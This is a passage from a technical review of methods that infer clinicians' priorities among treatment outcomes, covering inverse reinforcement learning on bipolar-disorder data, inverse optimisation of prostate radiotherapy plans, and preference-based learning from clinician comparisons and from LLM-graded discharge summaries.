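Luckett and colleagues tested the simplest version on simulated patients with a true ω of 0.25, repeating each test 500 times. With 100 patients and clinicians who were right 60% of the time (ρ = 0.60), the estimates averaged 0.29 with a standard deviation of 0.22, so a single study of that size could easily give an estimate of 0.10 or 0.50. With 500 patients, the standard deviation fell to 0.08. With 100 patients and clinicians who were right 80% of the time, the estimates averaged 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.06. Luckett, Laber and colleagues (2021) repeated the tests in the journal version and got similar results. With 100 patients, the estimates averaged 0.34 (standard deviation 0.24) at ρ = 0.60 and 0.25 (0.05) at ρ = 0.80.

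The treatment recommendations were more accurate than the estimated weights, because many patients' best treatment is the same over a wide range of ω. Even in the hardest of these tests, the learned policy chose the wrong treatment for only about 10% of patients. But it did no better than a policy that ignored Y, scoring 1.75 on the true composite outcome against 1.77. The best possible policy scored 1.90. Using the estimated weight began to give better results than ignoring Y with 200 patients, or with 100 patients and more reliable clinicians.

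Weights that vary by patient are harder still to recover. In the 2021 simulations, the typical error in θ was 0.60 even with 500 patients, which is large given that the only nonzero true coefficients were 1 and −0.5. The policy still chose the right treatment for 95% of patients.

### Antidepressants in bipolar disorder

Luckett and colleagues then applied the method to the Systematic Treatment Enhancement Program for Bipolar Disorder (STEP-BD), a large study of people whose illness alternates between depression and mania. Antidepressants may relieve the depression but can bring on mania in some patients. The researchers used the observational part of the study, in which clinicians chose treatments as they normally would. STEP-BD also included a randomised trial, but its treatments were assigned at random and so can't be used to infer anyone's priorities. Patients counted as treated if they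 took any of ten antidepressants.

One analysis weighed a depression score against a mania score, and the other weighed the depression score against the average severity of eight side effects, such as tremor, headache and poor memory. In this table, ω is the weight on depression, and figures for quantities that vary by patient are averages. The 2021 analysis used more patient characteristics than the 2017 one.

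| Second outcome | What varies by patient | ω (2017) | ρ (2017) | ω (2021) | ρ (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mania | Nothing | 0.115 | 0.403 | 0.039 | 0.431 |
| Mania | ρ | 0.115 | 0.405 | 0.039 | 0.440 |
| Mania | ρ and ω | 0.173 | 0.405 | 0.334 | 0.448 |
| Side effects | Nothing | 0.798 | 0.460 | 0.601 | 0.462 |
| Side effects | ρ | 0.034 | 0.482 | 0.100 | 0.472 |
| Side effects | ρ and ω | 0.239 | 0.460 | 0.378 | 0.487 |

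Every estimate of ρ is below one half, which means that under the fitted models, clinicians chose the worse of two treatments more often than not. This contradicts the assumption that clinicians try to choose the better treatment and usually succeed.

The weights are also unstable. In the 2017 side-effects analysis, the weight on depression went from 0.798 to 0.034 to 0.239 across the three versions. One point of depression counts as much as four points of side effects under the first weight, but only one twenty-eighth of a point under the second. Changing only the assumption about clinicians' mistakes changed the relative weight of the two outcomes more than a hundredfold.

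Luckett and colleagues report strong evidence that preferences differ between patients (p < 0.001 in both analyses), but the estimates don't show which patients differ. In the 2021 mania analysis, no coefficient in θ was more than 1.4 standard errors from zero. The coefficient for a history of substance abuse was 7.6 in 2017, which would mean that depression counted for far more in these patients, but −1.7 in 2021, which would mean that it counted for less.

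The treatment rule may be more useful than the weight. The simplest 2017 rule gives antidepressants only to patients with no history of substance abuse, up to about age 70. That fits the raw data, in which treated patients with a history of substance abuse had worse depression and apparently more mania. The estimated depression score was 2.351 under this rule and 2.480 under the clinicians' care, while the mania score was practically unchanged (lower is better for both). This comparison doesn't depend on ω, but the reported gains of 0.1% to 7.1% in the composite outcome do, so they aren't evidence that the weights are right.

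### How the method can pick the weight that clinicians follow least

The low values of ρ have a simple explanation in the likelihood. For any given ω, the best-fitting ρ is just the share of decisions that match, p = m(ω)/n. Putting this back into the formula gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\log L = p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at p = 0.5 and rises by the same amount in either direction. The method therefore looks for the weight whose match rate is furthest from one half, and a match rate of 30% is as good as one of 70%.

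Suppose doctors gave the higher vasopressor dose to 70 of 100 patients. With all the weight on blood pressure, the higher dose is best for everyone, and 70% of the decisions match. With all the weight on the kidneys, the lower dose is best for everyone, and 30% match. Both weightings have the same likelihood, so the method can't distinguish doctors who care only about blood pressure from doctors who care only about the kidneys and usually choose the wrong dose.

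This does less harm if the model describes clinicians exactly. If they follow some true weight 60% of the time, and mistakes are equally likely for every patient, every other weight has a match rate between 40% and 60%. With enough data, the method then picks the true weight, unless another weight reverses every recommendation. But real clinicians may not follow any single weight closely. If the best weight matches 55% of their decisions and the worst matches 40%, the method picks the worst, whose likelihood with 100 patients is about 4.5 times that of the best. Requiring ρ to be at least 0.5 would make the method pick the best weight instead.

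In the simplest 2017 mania analysis of STEP-BD, the chosen weight, 0.115, matched 40.3% of decisions. By the same reasoning, any weight with a lower match rate would have had a higher likelihood, so 0.115 must be the weight on the grid that matched the fewest decisions, and no weight can have matched more than 59.7%. In the side-effects analysis, every weight must have matched between 46% and 54%. The clinicians' choices hardly favoured any weight over another, which helps to explain why the estimate changed so much when the model changed.

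The simulations were unlikely to expose this problem. Luckett and colleagues generated the patients with formulas under which even ω = 1, the weight furthest from the true 0.25, leads to the right treatment for about half of them. On average, no weight's match rate fell below 50%, so the rate furthest from 50% was always the highest.

Letting ρ vary by patient creates another difficulty, because the model can treat a doctor's priorities as mistakes. For example, doctors who give equal weight to blood pressure and the kidneys, and are right about 70% of patients of every kind, might give the higher dose to 70% of patients with healthy kidneys and 30% of those with failing kidneys. Doctors who care only about blood pressure would produce the same records if they were right about 70% of patients with healthy kidneys but only 30% of the others. If the model allows ρ to depend on kidney function,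 both explanations have the same likelihood.

The 2021 journal version partly addresses this. Luckett and colleagues now say that the model as stated is not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data might not single out one answer, and they give conditions under which it is. One condition rules out a second weight that reverses the recommendation for every patient, as in the example of the 70 higher doses. A simpler condition, sufficient by itself, is that clinicians do better than chance for every patient. That would exclude the doctors who are usually wrong about failing kidneys.

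But the published search still accepts any value of ρ, and the new STEP-BD estimates, from 0.431 to 0.487, violate the simpler condition. By the same argument, the 2021 weights in the simplest versions, 0.039 and 0.601, are again the ones that clinicians followed least.

Restricting ρ wouldn't correct errors in the predicted outcomes, such as those from hidden confounders. These errors can make sound decisions look like mistakes.

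### Choosing a dose

Many treatment decisions, such as those in radiotherapy, are about how much to give. *Adaptive Weight Learning for Multiple Outcome Optimization with Continuous Treatment* (Wang and Wang, 2024) extends the approach to doses that can take any value. Wang and Wang point out that when benefit and toxicity both rise with the dose, every dose is Pareto-optimal, so the choice depends entirely on the weight.

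Their method replaces ρ with the noisy-choice model. The probability density of dose a for patient x is

$$f(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,a)}}{\int e^{\beta Q(x,t)}\,dt}, \qquad Q = \omega Q_Y + (1-\omega)Q_Z$$

where β plays the part that α played earlier. The likelihood now changes smoothly with the weight, so standard optimisation methods can find its peak without a grid. Wang and Wang also require β to be positive, which means that better doses must be more likely than worse ones. A weight can therefore gain nothing from being one that clinicians regularly go against.

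The method still can't estimate the weight precisely from unreliable decisions. In simulations with 100 patients and a true ω of 0.3, the standard deviation of the estimate was 0.275 when β was 0.15 and 0.189 when β was 0.25. The two outcomes must also respond differently to the dose, because if they rose and fell together, every weight would favour the same dose.

Wang and Wang applied the method to 80 patients who had received radiotherapy for 121 tumours, using liver function to measure toxicity. They could check the inferred weight against a known one, which is rare in this field, because the doses had been chosen with an expert table in mind. The table scored the best result (no toxicity and no tumour progression) at 100% and the worst at 0%. Toxicity alone scored 40% and progression alone 60%, so toxicity had a weight of 0.60 and progression 0.40.

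The estimated weight on toxicity was 0.55, which Wang and Wang consider close to the experts' figure of 0.60, but their 95% confidence interval, 0.525 to 0.586, excludes that figure. The interval is probably too narrow. Its formula assumes that errors in the two dose-response curves shrink faster than 1/√n as the number of patients, n, grows, but errors in ordinary regression shrink only at that rate. With 80 patients, uncertainty about what each dose does could easily account for the difference.

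The estimate of β was 28.8, so a dose that scored five percentage points higher was about four times as likely to be chosen. The doses patients received scored 82.4% by the experts' weights, compared with 75.1% for random doses and 84.0% for the learned policy. These clinicians look much more consistent than those in STEP-BD, as one might expect if they were working from an explicit table. However, all three scores come from the fitted curves, and nobody treated patients with the learned policy.

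When the weight could vary by patient, toxicity had a lower weight for patients with tumours of 5 cm or more (0.51) than for those with smaller tumours (0.65). It makes sense to tolerate more toxicity when the tumour is more dangerous. But the p-value was 0.07, and tumour size was one of four characteristics that Wang and Wang examined. If the clinicians applied the same table to everyone, the difference must also come from something other than their stated weights.

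### Asking patients instead

*Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* doesn't use clinicians' choices to infer the weights at all. Patients fill in a questionnaire, for example rating how far they agree with certain statements or how important certain activities are to them. The method assumes that each patient has a hidden preference, h, which affects every answer. For a yes-or-no question l,

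$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = \alpha_{l0} + \alpha_{l1}h$$

where α_l1 measures how strongly the question reflects the preference. The program alternates between estimating the questions' coefficients and estimating each patient's h until the two settle down. It then gives efficacy a weight of Φ(h) and low toxicity a weight of 1 − Φ(h), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

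The weights can change between stages of treatment. In the paper's example, a student with epilepsy accepts more seizures and gives up driving to keep a clear head at college, but wants the opposite after moving to the suburbs. At each stage, the program combines that stage's weights with the outcomes and grows a decision tree that assigns treatments. It starts with the last stage and works backwards, so that each decision takes the later ones into account.

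So far the evidence comes only from simulations. With two treatments, one stage and 300 patients, APP-RL chose the best treatment for 87% of patients, compared with 71% for an earlier questionnaire method by Butler and colleagues. With three treatments at each of two stages and at least 1,000 patients, APP-RL chose the best treatment at both stages for 82% to 94% of patients. The comparison with the earlier method is weak evidence about which method estimates preferences better. Both used the questionnaire answers, but the best treatments in the simulation followed a tree-shaped rule, which suits APP-RL, while the earlier method used linear models.

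A questionnaire can show that one patient cares more about efficacy than another, but treatment choices could also show where the two outcomes count equally. With the questionnaire alone, that point depends on an assumption about the scale of h. If every patient's h rises by 0.5, the coefficients α_l0 can be changed to keep every answer exactly as likely as before. But the weight on efficacy for a patient who was at h = 0 rises from 0.50 to 0.69, which could change the recommended treatment. The simulations couldn't reveal this problem because the patients' true weights followed the same formula as the method's. Asking patients to choose between treatments with stated chances of benefit and harm would help, because each choice shows whether the patient's weight is above or below a known break-even point.

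## Recovering weights from approved radiotherapy plans

Radiotherapy planners set explicit weights because treatment-planning software requires them. But they choose these weights to get an acceptable plan, not to describe their priorities. Researchers therefore work back from the approved plan to the weights that would explain it. Most of the studies concern prostate cancer, where the bladder and rectum lie so close to the target that sparing one organ often means giving more radiation to the other.

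### How software computes a plan

In intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT), a machine aims X-ray beams at the tumour from several directions. Planning software divides each beam into narrow beamlets, whose strengths the machine can set separately, and the patient's body into small blocks called voxels. The dose in voxel v is

$$d_v = \sum_b D_{vb}\,x_b$$

where x_b is the strength of beamlet b and D_vb is the dose that one unit of it delivers to that voxel. The software then looks for the beamlet strengths that minimise

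$$\alpha_1 f_1(x) + \alpha_2 f_2(x) + \dots + \alpha_K f_K(x)$$

Each f is a penalty for unwanted dose and each α is its weight, so this is a linear reward with the sign reversed. A typical penalty is the average number of grays by which the dose to an organ's voxels exceeds some threshold. Many models also penalise too little dose to the tumour. Others set fixed limits on the tumour dose and use the weights only to divide the unavoidable dose among healthy tissues. *Trade-off preservation in inverse multi-objective convex optimization* (Chan and Lee, 2017), for example, required every tumour voxel to receive between 78 and 81.9 grays.

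Planners usually find the weights by trial and error. They guess the weights, let the software compute a plan, look at the doses, change the weights and try again. *Prescription Value-Based Automatic Optimization of Importance Factors in Inverse Planning* describes this as the most common method, although it is slow. Planners can't tell from a weight what dose a particular patient's rectum will receive until the software has solved the whole problem. Even with Chan and Lee's simplified model, one solution took about three to six minutes for each of three example patients.

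### From the plan back to the weights

Working back from a plan to its weights is called inverse optimisation. It differs from what radiotherapists call "inverse planning", which is the ordinary calculation, so named because it starts from the desired dose. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) reviews the field and treats inverse reinforcement learning as the branch that deals with long sequences of decisions. The procedure for a radiotherapy plan is as follows.

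1. Write down the planning problem, with its penalties and dose limits, but leave the weights blank.
2. Calculate the approved plan's score on each penalty.
3. Look for weights under which no possible plan has a lower weighted total.
4. If there are none, choose the weights under which the approved plan comes closest to the best possible total.
5. Put these weights into the planning problem and compare the resulting plan with the approved one.

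The theory of linear programming makes it possible to carry out step 3 without comparing the approved plan with every possible plan. Suppose the planning problem is to minimise the weighted total α′Cx subject to Ax ≥ b and x ≥ 0, where Cx lists the penalties and the rows of A and b express the limits. If non-negative numbers p, one for each limit, satisfy A′p ≤ C′α, then no possible plan has a weighted total below b′p. For the p that maximises b′p, this bound equals the lowest total that any plan can reach, so the approved plan x̂ is optimal if its total equals the bound.

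When it does not, the gap can be measured in two ways. The absolute error is the difference α′Cx̂ − b′p, with the weights adding up to 1. The relative error is the ratio of α′Cx̂ to b′p. To minimise the ratio, researchers can fix the floor at 1 and solve

$$\min_{\alpha,\,p}\ \alpha' C\hat{x} \quad\text{subject to}\quad A'p \le C'\alpha,\quad b'p = 1,\quad \alpha \ge 0,\ p \ge 0$$

and then rescale the weights. This finds the weights and the floor in a single calculation, whereas Abbeel and Ng's search has to find a new best policy in every round. Chan, Craig and colleagues (2014), in *Generalized Inverse Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Cancer Therapy*, developed the approach for plans that are not exactly optimal, and used it to recover suitable weights from past approved plans for prostate cancer.

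### A two-organ example

In an invented example, the software can produce three plans for a patient, or any blend of them. The penalties are the average doses to the bladder and rectum, and the two weights add up to 1.

| Plan | Bladder dose (grays) | Rectum dose (grays) | Best when the bladder's weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 26 | above 0.75 |
| B | 10 | 20 | between 0.33 and 0.75 |
| C | 16 | 17 | below 0.33 |

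If the clinician approves plan B, any bladder weight from 0.33 to 0.75 explains the choice. (Why decisions leave weights undetermined in this way is the subject of a later section.)

Now suppose that the clinician approves a plan that gives 12 grays to the bladder and 23 to the rectum. Plan B is better for both organs, so no weights make the approved plan optimal, and the answer depends on how the researcher measures the error:

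| Bladder's weight | Approved plan's total | Lowest possible total | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 14.75 | 12.50 | 2.25 | 1.18 |
| 0.33 | 19.33 | 16.67 | 2.67 | 1.16 |

The absolute error is smallest at a bladder weight of 0.75, which makes a gray to the bladder three times as bad as a gray to the rectum. The relative error is smallest at 0.33, which makes it half as bad. Minimising the absolute error amounts to lowering both doses by the same number of grays until no further reduction is possible, which happens between plans A and B. Minimising the relative error amounts to lowering both by the same percentage, which reaches the limit between B and C. The approved plan doesn't show which of these results the clinician would have preferred.

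Both answers are also break-even weights. At 0.75, plans A and B tie, so the software could return either, although their rectal doses differ by 6 grays. Real planning problems have far more than three extreme plans, so the differences between neighbouring plans should be much smaller.

### Keeping the planner's trade-offs

Chan and Lee tested inverse optimisation on 24 past prostate treatments from Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto. The clinic's software had solved a more complicated problem with more objectives, so its plans were unlikely to be optimal for the researchers' model. That model had five penalties, one each for the bladder, the rectum, the two femoral heads (the tops of the thigh bones) and a ring of healthy tissue around the tumour. Each penalty added up the squares of the doses in excess of a threshold, which was 30 grays for the femoral heads and 50 for the rest.

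An earlier method, by Keshavarz and colleagues (2011), looks for weights that come as close as possible to satisfying the mathematical conditions for an optimal plan. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy them, so the researcher has to fix one weight at 1. When Chan and Lee tried this on the first patient, whichever structure had its weight fixed received most of the total weight. The bladder received 97%, the rectum 87%, and each of the other three structures over 99%. The plan made with the bladder's weight fixed also broke the hospital's rule that less than half of the rectum may receive more than 50 grays.

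Chan and Lee's own method reduces all the penalties by the same proportion, as far as the physics and the dose limits allow:

$$\min_{\varepsilon,\,x}\ \varepsilon \quad\text{subject to}\quad f_k(x) \le \varepsilon f_k(\hat{x}) \ \text{ for every } k$$

together with the usual limits on the plan. The weights come out of the same calculation. Each one measures how much further ε could fall if the limit on that organ's penalty were slightly looser. These are the results for three patients:

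| Patient | Bladder | Rectum | Left femoral head | Right femoral head | Ring | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.935 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.049 | 0.812 |
| 2 | 0.932 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.036 | 0.803 |
| 3 | 0.471 | 0.412 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.076 | 0.712 |

Across the 24 patients, the penalties shrank far more evenly under Chan and Lee's method than under the earlier one (an average variance of 0.004, against 0.938). Their method is designed to achieve this evenness, so the doses to each organ are a fairer test. For the first patient, the recovered weights produced a plan much like the approved one, and Chan and Lee report similar results for the others. The calculation took half an hour on average, compared with 23 seconds for the earlier method. A faster approximation took under ten minutes and gave nearly the same weights.

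The last column of the table suggests that every penalty in these plans could have been 19% to 29% lower at the same time. Improvements this large probably appear possible because the simplified model left out something that constrained the real plans, not because the planners overlooked them. Either way, the weights are exactly right only for a somewhat different plan that the clinicians never saw.

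The weights also differ enormously between patients. Because the penalties add up squared doses over a whole organ, a unit of penalty means something different in each patient, so the weights don't show that the clinicians cared almost exclusively about the rectum in the first patient and hardly at all in the second. Even with comparable units, a recovered weight depends on anatomy. Suppose a planner always brings the rectum's average dose down to 21 grays. In the two-organ example, this leads to a plan between A and B and a bladder weight of 0.75. In a patient whose rectum lies closer to the tumour, reaching 21 grays might require giving the bladder a much higher dose, and the recovered bladder weight would be lower, although the planner followed the same rule.

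### Goodness of fit and redundant penalties

Chan, Lee and Terekhov (2015), in another paper titled *Inverse Optimization*, propose a measure of how well recovered weights explain a plan. It resembles the R² of a regression and runs from 0 to 1:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{error under the best weights}}{\text{average error under the candidate weights}}$$

Each constraint that bounds the possible plans gives one set of candidate weights. The two-organ example has four sets, with bladder weights of 0, 0.33, 0.75 and 1. Under these weights, the approved plan's total exceeds the lowest possible total by 35%, 16%, 18% and 50% respectively. The smallest excess is 16% and the average is about 30%, so ρ is 1 − 0.16/0.30, or roughly 0.46.

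Chan, Lee and Terekhov applied the measure to one prostate patient's plan, starting with a few penalties and adding more:

| Penalties in the model | Number | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Bladder and rectum doses above 70 grays | 2 | 0.724 |
| The same, plus maximum doses to the femoral heads | 4 | 0.737 |
| The same, plus average doses to the bladder and rectum | 6 | 0.947 |
| All the penalties considered | 18 | 0.948 |

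Twelve extra penalties improved the fit by only 0.001. When the researchers added a term that discouraged large weights, they could also drop the penalties above 70 grays and still get a ρ of 0.947, using only average doses to the bladder and rectum and maximum doses to the femoral heads. Yet bladder dose above 70 grays had carried about a third of the total weight in the six-penalty model, so this plan can't show whether the planner worried about high doses to parts of the bladder or only about its average dose. Ajayi, Lee and Schaefer (2022) developed ways to choose a small set of penalties from past prostate plans in *Objective Selection for Cancer Treatment*. They report that the chosen penalties closely represent clinicians' preferences, judging by the doses in the resulting plans. This is good evidence that the penalties are enough to reproduce the plans, but another small set might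 do equally well.

A high ρ doesn't mean the weights are correct. Chan, Lee and Terekhov also tested the measure on a simulated factory whose true costs they knew. With no restrictions on the costs, ρ was 0.999, but the estimated cost of holding an hour's production in stock was $209,895 instead of $4. The observed schedule held no stock, so a huge cost for stock made the schedule look almost perfect. A radiotherapy model could go wrong in the same way if it used the absolute error and included a penalty that was already zero in the approved plan. Restricting the factory's costs using prior knowledge lowered ρ to 0.906 but gave much more realistic estimates.

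### Predicting weights for a new patient

Recovered weights are useful for planning if software can predict them before a plan exists. In *Models for predicting objective function weights in prostate cancer IMRT*, Boutilier, Lee and colleagues (2015) recovered weights from the plans of 315 patients and trained three models to predict them from anatomy. The models used measurements of how much the bladder and rectum overlap with the target area when its outline is expanded by a few millimetres. All three did about equally well, and significantly better than giving every patient the average weights.

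The logistic regression model's predictions were 73% closer than the average to the recovered bladder weights and 74% closer to the recovered rectum weights. The plans improved less. The share of the rectum receiving at least 70 grays was 35% closer to its value in the clinical plan, and the share of the bladder receiving that dose was 29% closer. As in the vasopressor example, a large change in a weight may have little effect on the treatment.

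These results also support the view that recovered weights partly reflect patient anatomy. This is harmless if the aim is to produce plans like those clinicians approve, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to interpret the weights as clinicians' values or use them in a different model.

Another approach is to predict the whole dose distribution for the new patient and then recover weights from the prediction. *Gamma knife knowledge‐based planning with isocenter selection* does this for the Gamma Knife, which focuses many beams on small targets in the brain. Because the predicted doses contain errors and the planning problem is very large, the paper uses a simplified linear version and minimises the relative error. Other software looks for a deliverable plan that matches the predicted dose as closely as possible, apparently without using weights. But *OpenKBP-Opt*, an evaluation of 76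 automated planning systems, uses the same theory of floors and limits to show how such matching relates to a weighted planning problem. In *Model Fitting in Generalized Inverse Linear Optimization*, Babier, Chan and colleagues fit one set of weights to several plans at once, so the result depends less on the peculiarities of any single plan.

### Plans of uneven quality

All these methods treat the approved plan as a good example, but a planner working by trial and error may stop at the first plan that is good enough. *Expert-Guided Inverse Optimization for Convex Constraint Inference* (2022) criticizes earlier radiotherapy studies for using only accepted plans and not considering whether these met the clinical guidelines. It infers the limits a plan must satisfy, rather than the weights.

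Ahmadi, McNutt and Ghobadi (2024), in *Improving Observed Decisions' Quality using Inverse Optimization*, try to improve an approved plan directly. The user picks a dose limit to tighten, such as the one for the rectum. The program looks for a plan that improves on this limit, stays close to the original and meets all the other limits. A number between 0 and 1 sets the balance between closeness and improvement. Ahmadi and colleagues applied the method to four prostate patients and report lower doses to healthy organs with comparable target coverage.

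With this method, the user decides what counts as an improvement, and closeness to the original plan stands in for any unwritten preferences. This is different from learning weights from a mixture of good and poor plans. If the original plan has a flaw that the user didn't think to change, the new plan will tend to have it too.

### Easier than intensive care, but not easy

Weights are easier to infer from radiotherapy plans than from intensive-care records because software can calculate the dose from any plan, including plans that no clinician has ever chosen. Counterfactual IRL, by contrast, has to estimate the effects of untried treatments from other patients' data. A radiotherapy plan is also a single decision, so there are no long-run values to estimate, and the record of it is complete. Chan, Lee and Terekhov didn't have the beamlet strengths for their patient, but they could calculate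 every penalty from the dose distribution.

However, the physics determines only the dose, not its effect on the patient. Like a GP's tacit weight on diabetes, a weight on rectal dose still mixes belief (how much an extra gray raises the risk of bleeding) with value (how much the bleeding matters). It may also reflect facts that the scan doesn't show, such as bowel disease, which would make a clinician want a lower rectal dose.

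Planning software also influences which plans clinicians approve. If a hospital's standard settings give heavy weight to sparing the rectum, the first acceptable plan will tend to spare it, and a planner who accepts that plan will seem to share the priority. Reading the planner's final settings wouldn't solve this, because planners adjust them to steer the software, which may use different penalties from the researchers' model. The drafts that the planner rejected might reveal more. The software produced both the rejected and accepted plans for the same patient, so the choice between them gives some evidence of the planner's own priorities.

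## Learning weights from comparisons between patient courses

A planner who rejects one draft and accepts another has compared them, even if nobody records the comparison. Preference-based learning deliberately collects such comparisons and fits a reward to them.

A clinician comparing two patient courses only has to decide whether a particular gain outweighs a particular loss, and doesn't have to state a weight, such as how many days without dialysis are worth one day without a ventilator. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) write in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that comparisons are often easier for people to give than numerical rewards, citing a 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues, but they did not test this on clinicians. The research on rheumatologists gives some indirect support, since models fitted to the doctors' judgements of whole patients predicted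 new judgements far better than the doctors' stated weights did.

Learning from comparisons also doesn't require the recorded treatment to be good. If doctors routinely keep patients sedated for too long, IRL will learn weights that favour long sedation, but someone comparing two patient courses can prefer the one without excessive sedation. Researchers can therefore include patients who died, whom Yu and colleagues left out of their ventilation study. However, the people making the comparisons need good judgement.

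### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual model for such answers comes from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. Each option has a positive strength, and the odds of preferring A to B equal the ratio of their strengths. If the strength of a course is e^R, where R is its total reward, then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

where A ≻ B means that the clinician prefers A. This is the noisy-choice model with two whole courses as the options. Under a linear reward,

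$$R_A - R_B = w_1(F_{A1}-F_{B1}) + \dots + w_k(F_{Ak}-F_{Bk})$$

where F_A1 is course A's total on the first component. Anything the two courses have in common cancels out. Fitting the weights is then a logistic regression without a constant term, and its inputs are the differences between the courses.

Suppose course A has two more ventilator-free days than course B but one fewer dialysis-free day. With weights of 0.6 on ventilator-free days and 0.4 on dialysis-free days, the difference in reward is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, so a clinician prefers A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or 0.69. The two courses have equal reward when the weights are one third and two thirds. If A were better on both measures, every set of positive weights would favour it, and we would learn almost nothing about the trade-off from the clinician's answer.

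As with the vasopressor doses, answers to one kind of pair can't separate the weights from the clinician's consistency. A clinician with an α of 1 and a weight of 0.6 on ventilator-free days chooses A 69% of the time, and so does one with an α of 2 and a weight of 0.47. A second kind of pair, with one more ventilator-free day against one fewer dialysis-free day, can distinguish them, because the first clinician would choose the extra ventilator-free day 55% of the time and the second 47%. Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 280 answers. If the trade were four days against four, the figures would be 69% and 37%, and about 17 answers would be enough. Larger trades reduce the number of answers needed in this way only if clinicians are as consistent about large trade-offs as about small ones, which is an assumption of the model.

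### Choosing which courses to compare

Clinicians have little time, so researchers try to choose comparisons whose answers will be informative. The simplest approach is to draw pairs of recorded courses at random. Uncertainty sampling picks the recorded pair for which the clinician's answer is hardest to predict from earlier answers. Both methods can only show clinicians what happened to past patients. Pace and colleagues illustrate this problem with an artificial task in which every recorded course passes through the same bad state. Comparing those courses reveals little about how bad the state is, because none of them avoids it.

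Their own method, Sim-OPRL, generates simulated courses:

1. Learn from the records how patients respond to treatment, and where the records leave this uncertain.
2. Fit several reward models to the answers collected so far.
3. Find the best policy for each reward model, with a penalty for treatments whose effects are uncertain.
4. Simulate courses under these policies, and show the expert a pair on which the reward models disagree most.
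5. Add the answer and go back to step 2.

Every policy in step 3 could still be the best, so the program's questions leave out courses that no sensible policy would produce. In the artificial task, Sim-OPRL needed about 4 comparisons, while uncertainty sampling needed about 30.

The medical experiment used a sepsis simulator in which antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation could each be turned on or off. The program started with 10,000 recorded courses of up to 20 steps. Sim-OPRL needed an average of 225 comparisons over six runs to get within 20 points of the best possible policy on a 100-point scale, while uncertainty sampling needed 642. A method that could try out treatments directly in the simulator needed 75.

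The answers came from the simulator's own reward, which was +1 for a patient who survived and −1 for one who died, and not from clinicians. The experiment shows that well-chosen questions can save effort, but it didn't involve any trade-off between goals, because the reward depended only on survival. Pace and colleagues point out that simulated courses would also spare hospitals from showing experts real patients' records. But if the program wrongly predicts how patients respond, a clinician might have to compare two courses that could never happen.

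In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*, Giordani, Even and colleagues (2026) avoid this by taking their pairs from real patients. They consider a single choice between two treatments for Parkinson's disease, levodopa and dopamine agonists, with 13 outcomes that include tremor, hallucinations and sleep. A clinician would see two sets of outcomes and the patient's sex, age group and length of illness, but not which treatments produced the outcomes. Hiding the treatments should stop clinicians from favouring the drug they normally prescribe. The program picks the comparison expected to be most informative about which treatment is better for the target patients. It can skip a pair with a very uncertain answer if neither answer would affect that conclusion.

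The tests again used a simulated clinician whose weights depended on age and sex. When the two treatments differed mildly, 80 comparisons chosen this way gave an average squared error of 0.0024 in the estimated treatment effect. The error was 0.0087 with a standard method designed to learn the clinician's preferences as a whole, and 0.0106 with random pairs. When the treatments were nearly identical, the targeted method did no better than the standard one.

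Both studies found that asking about the decision was more efficient than asking about the reward in general. But the program then learns little about trade-offs that don't affect the present choice, so the reward may not suit another treatment. Giordani and colleagues add that the reward may be less accurate for groups of patients who are rare in the target population.

### Comparisons drawn from discharge summaries

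Tan, Chan and colleagues tried to get comparisons without asking clinicians for any. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (April 2026), they had a language model grade the discharge summaries that doctors write when a hospital stay ends. They call the method Clinical Narrative-informed Preference Rewards (CN-PR).

The data came from 25,370 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-IV, of which 3,877 ended in death. Each record ran from up to 24 hours before the sepsis diagnosis to 48 hours after it, in four-hour steps, with 48 measurements and five dose levels each for fluids and vasopressors. The language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read the narrative parts of each summary and gave the stay one of five grades:

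- **1:** an abrupt death, possibly with avoidable elements
- **2:** death after a long or inevitable decline
- **3:** survival with severe lasting harm, or discharge to end-of-life care
- **4:** partial recovery
- **5:** good recovery

It also scored each summary from 0 to 1 for how much it revealed about the treatment of sepsis. The program then paired stays with different grades and treated the higher grade as the preferred course. A neural network assigned a reward to each step, and the total for a course went into the Bradley–Terry model. For a preferred course A and a rejected course B, the training procedure minimised

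$$\Delta\,\eta_A\,\eta_B\,\log\left(1+e^{\,m-(R_A-R_B)}\right), \qquad m = m_0 + c\,\Delta$$

where Δ is the gap between the grades, η_A and η_B are the relevance scores, and m is a margin that grows with the gap. (A further term keeps the individual rewards small.) Without the margin and the multipliers, this is the standard way to fit a Bradley–Terry model. The margin pushes the two totals further apart than the ordering alone requires. The multipliers make some pairs count for more. A pair with grades of 5 and 2 and relevance scores of 0.9 counts 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 2.43, while a pair with grades of 5 and 4 and relevance scores of 0.5 counts only 0.25.

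This gives the most influence to the pairs that are least informative about trade-offs. A patient who went home well did better in nearly every respect than one who died, so almost any sensible weights would predict that answer. The formula also sets the same margin between death and survival with severe harm (grades 2 and 3) as between partial and good recovery (grades 4 and 5), a value judgement nobody asked clinicians to make. As with the heparin reward, clinicians have no weights to check.

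Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, graded 150 of the summaries on the same scale. Tan and colleagues measured agreement with a quadratic-weighted κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement and penalises large disagreements more heavily:

| | Two clinicians | Language model and a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| κ for the grade | 0.917 | 0.910 |
| Same grade | 73.6% | 72.2% |
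| Within one grade | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| κ for relevance | 0.684 | 0.661 |

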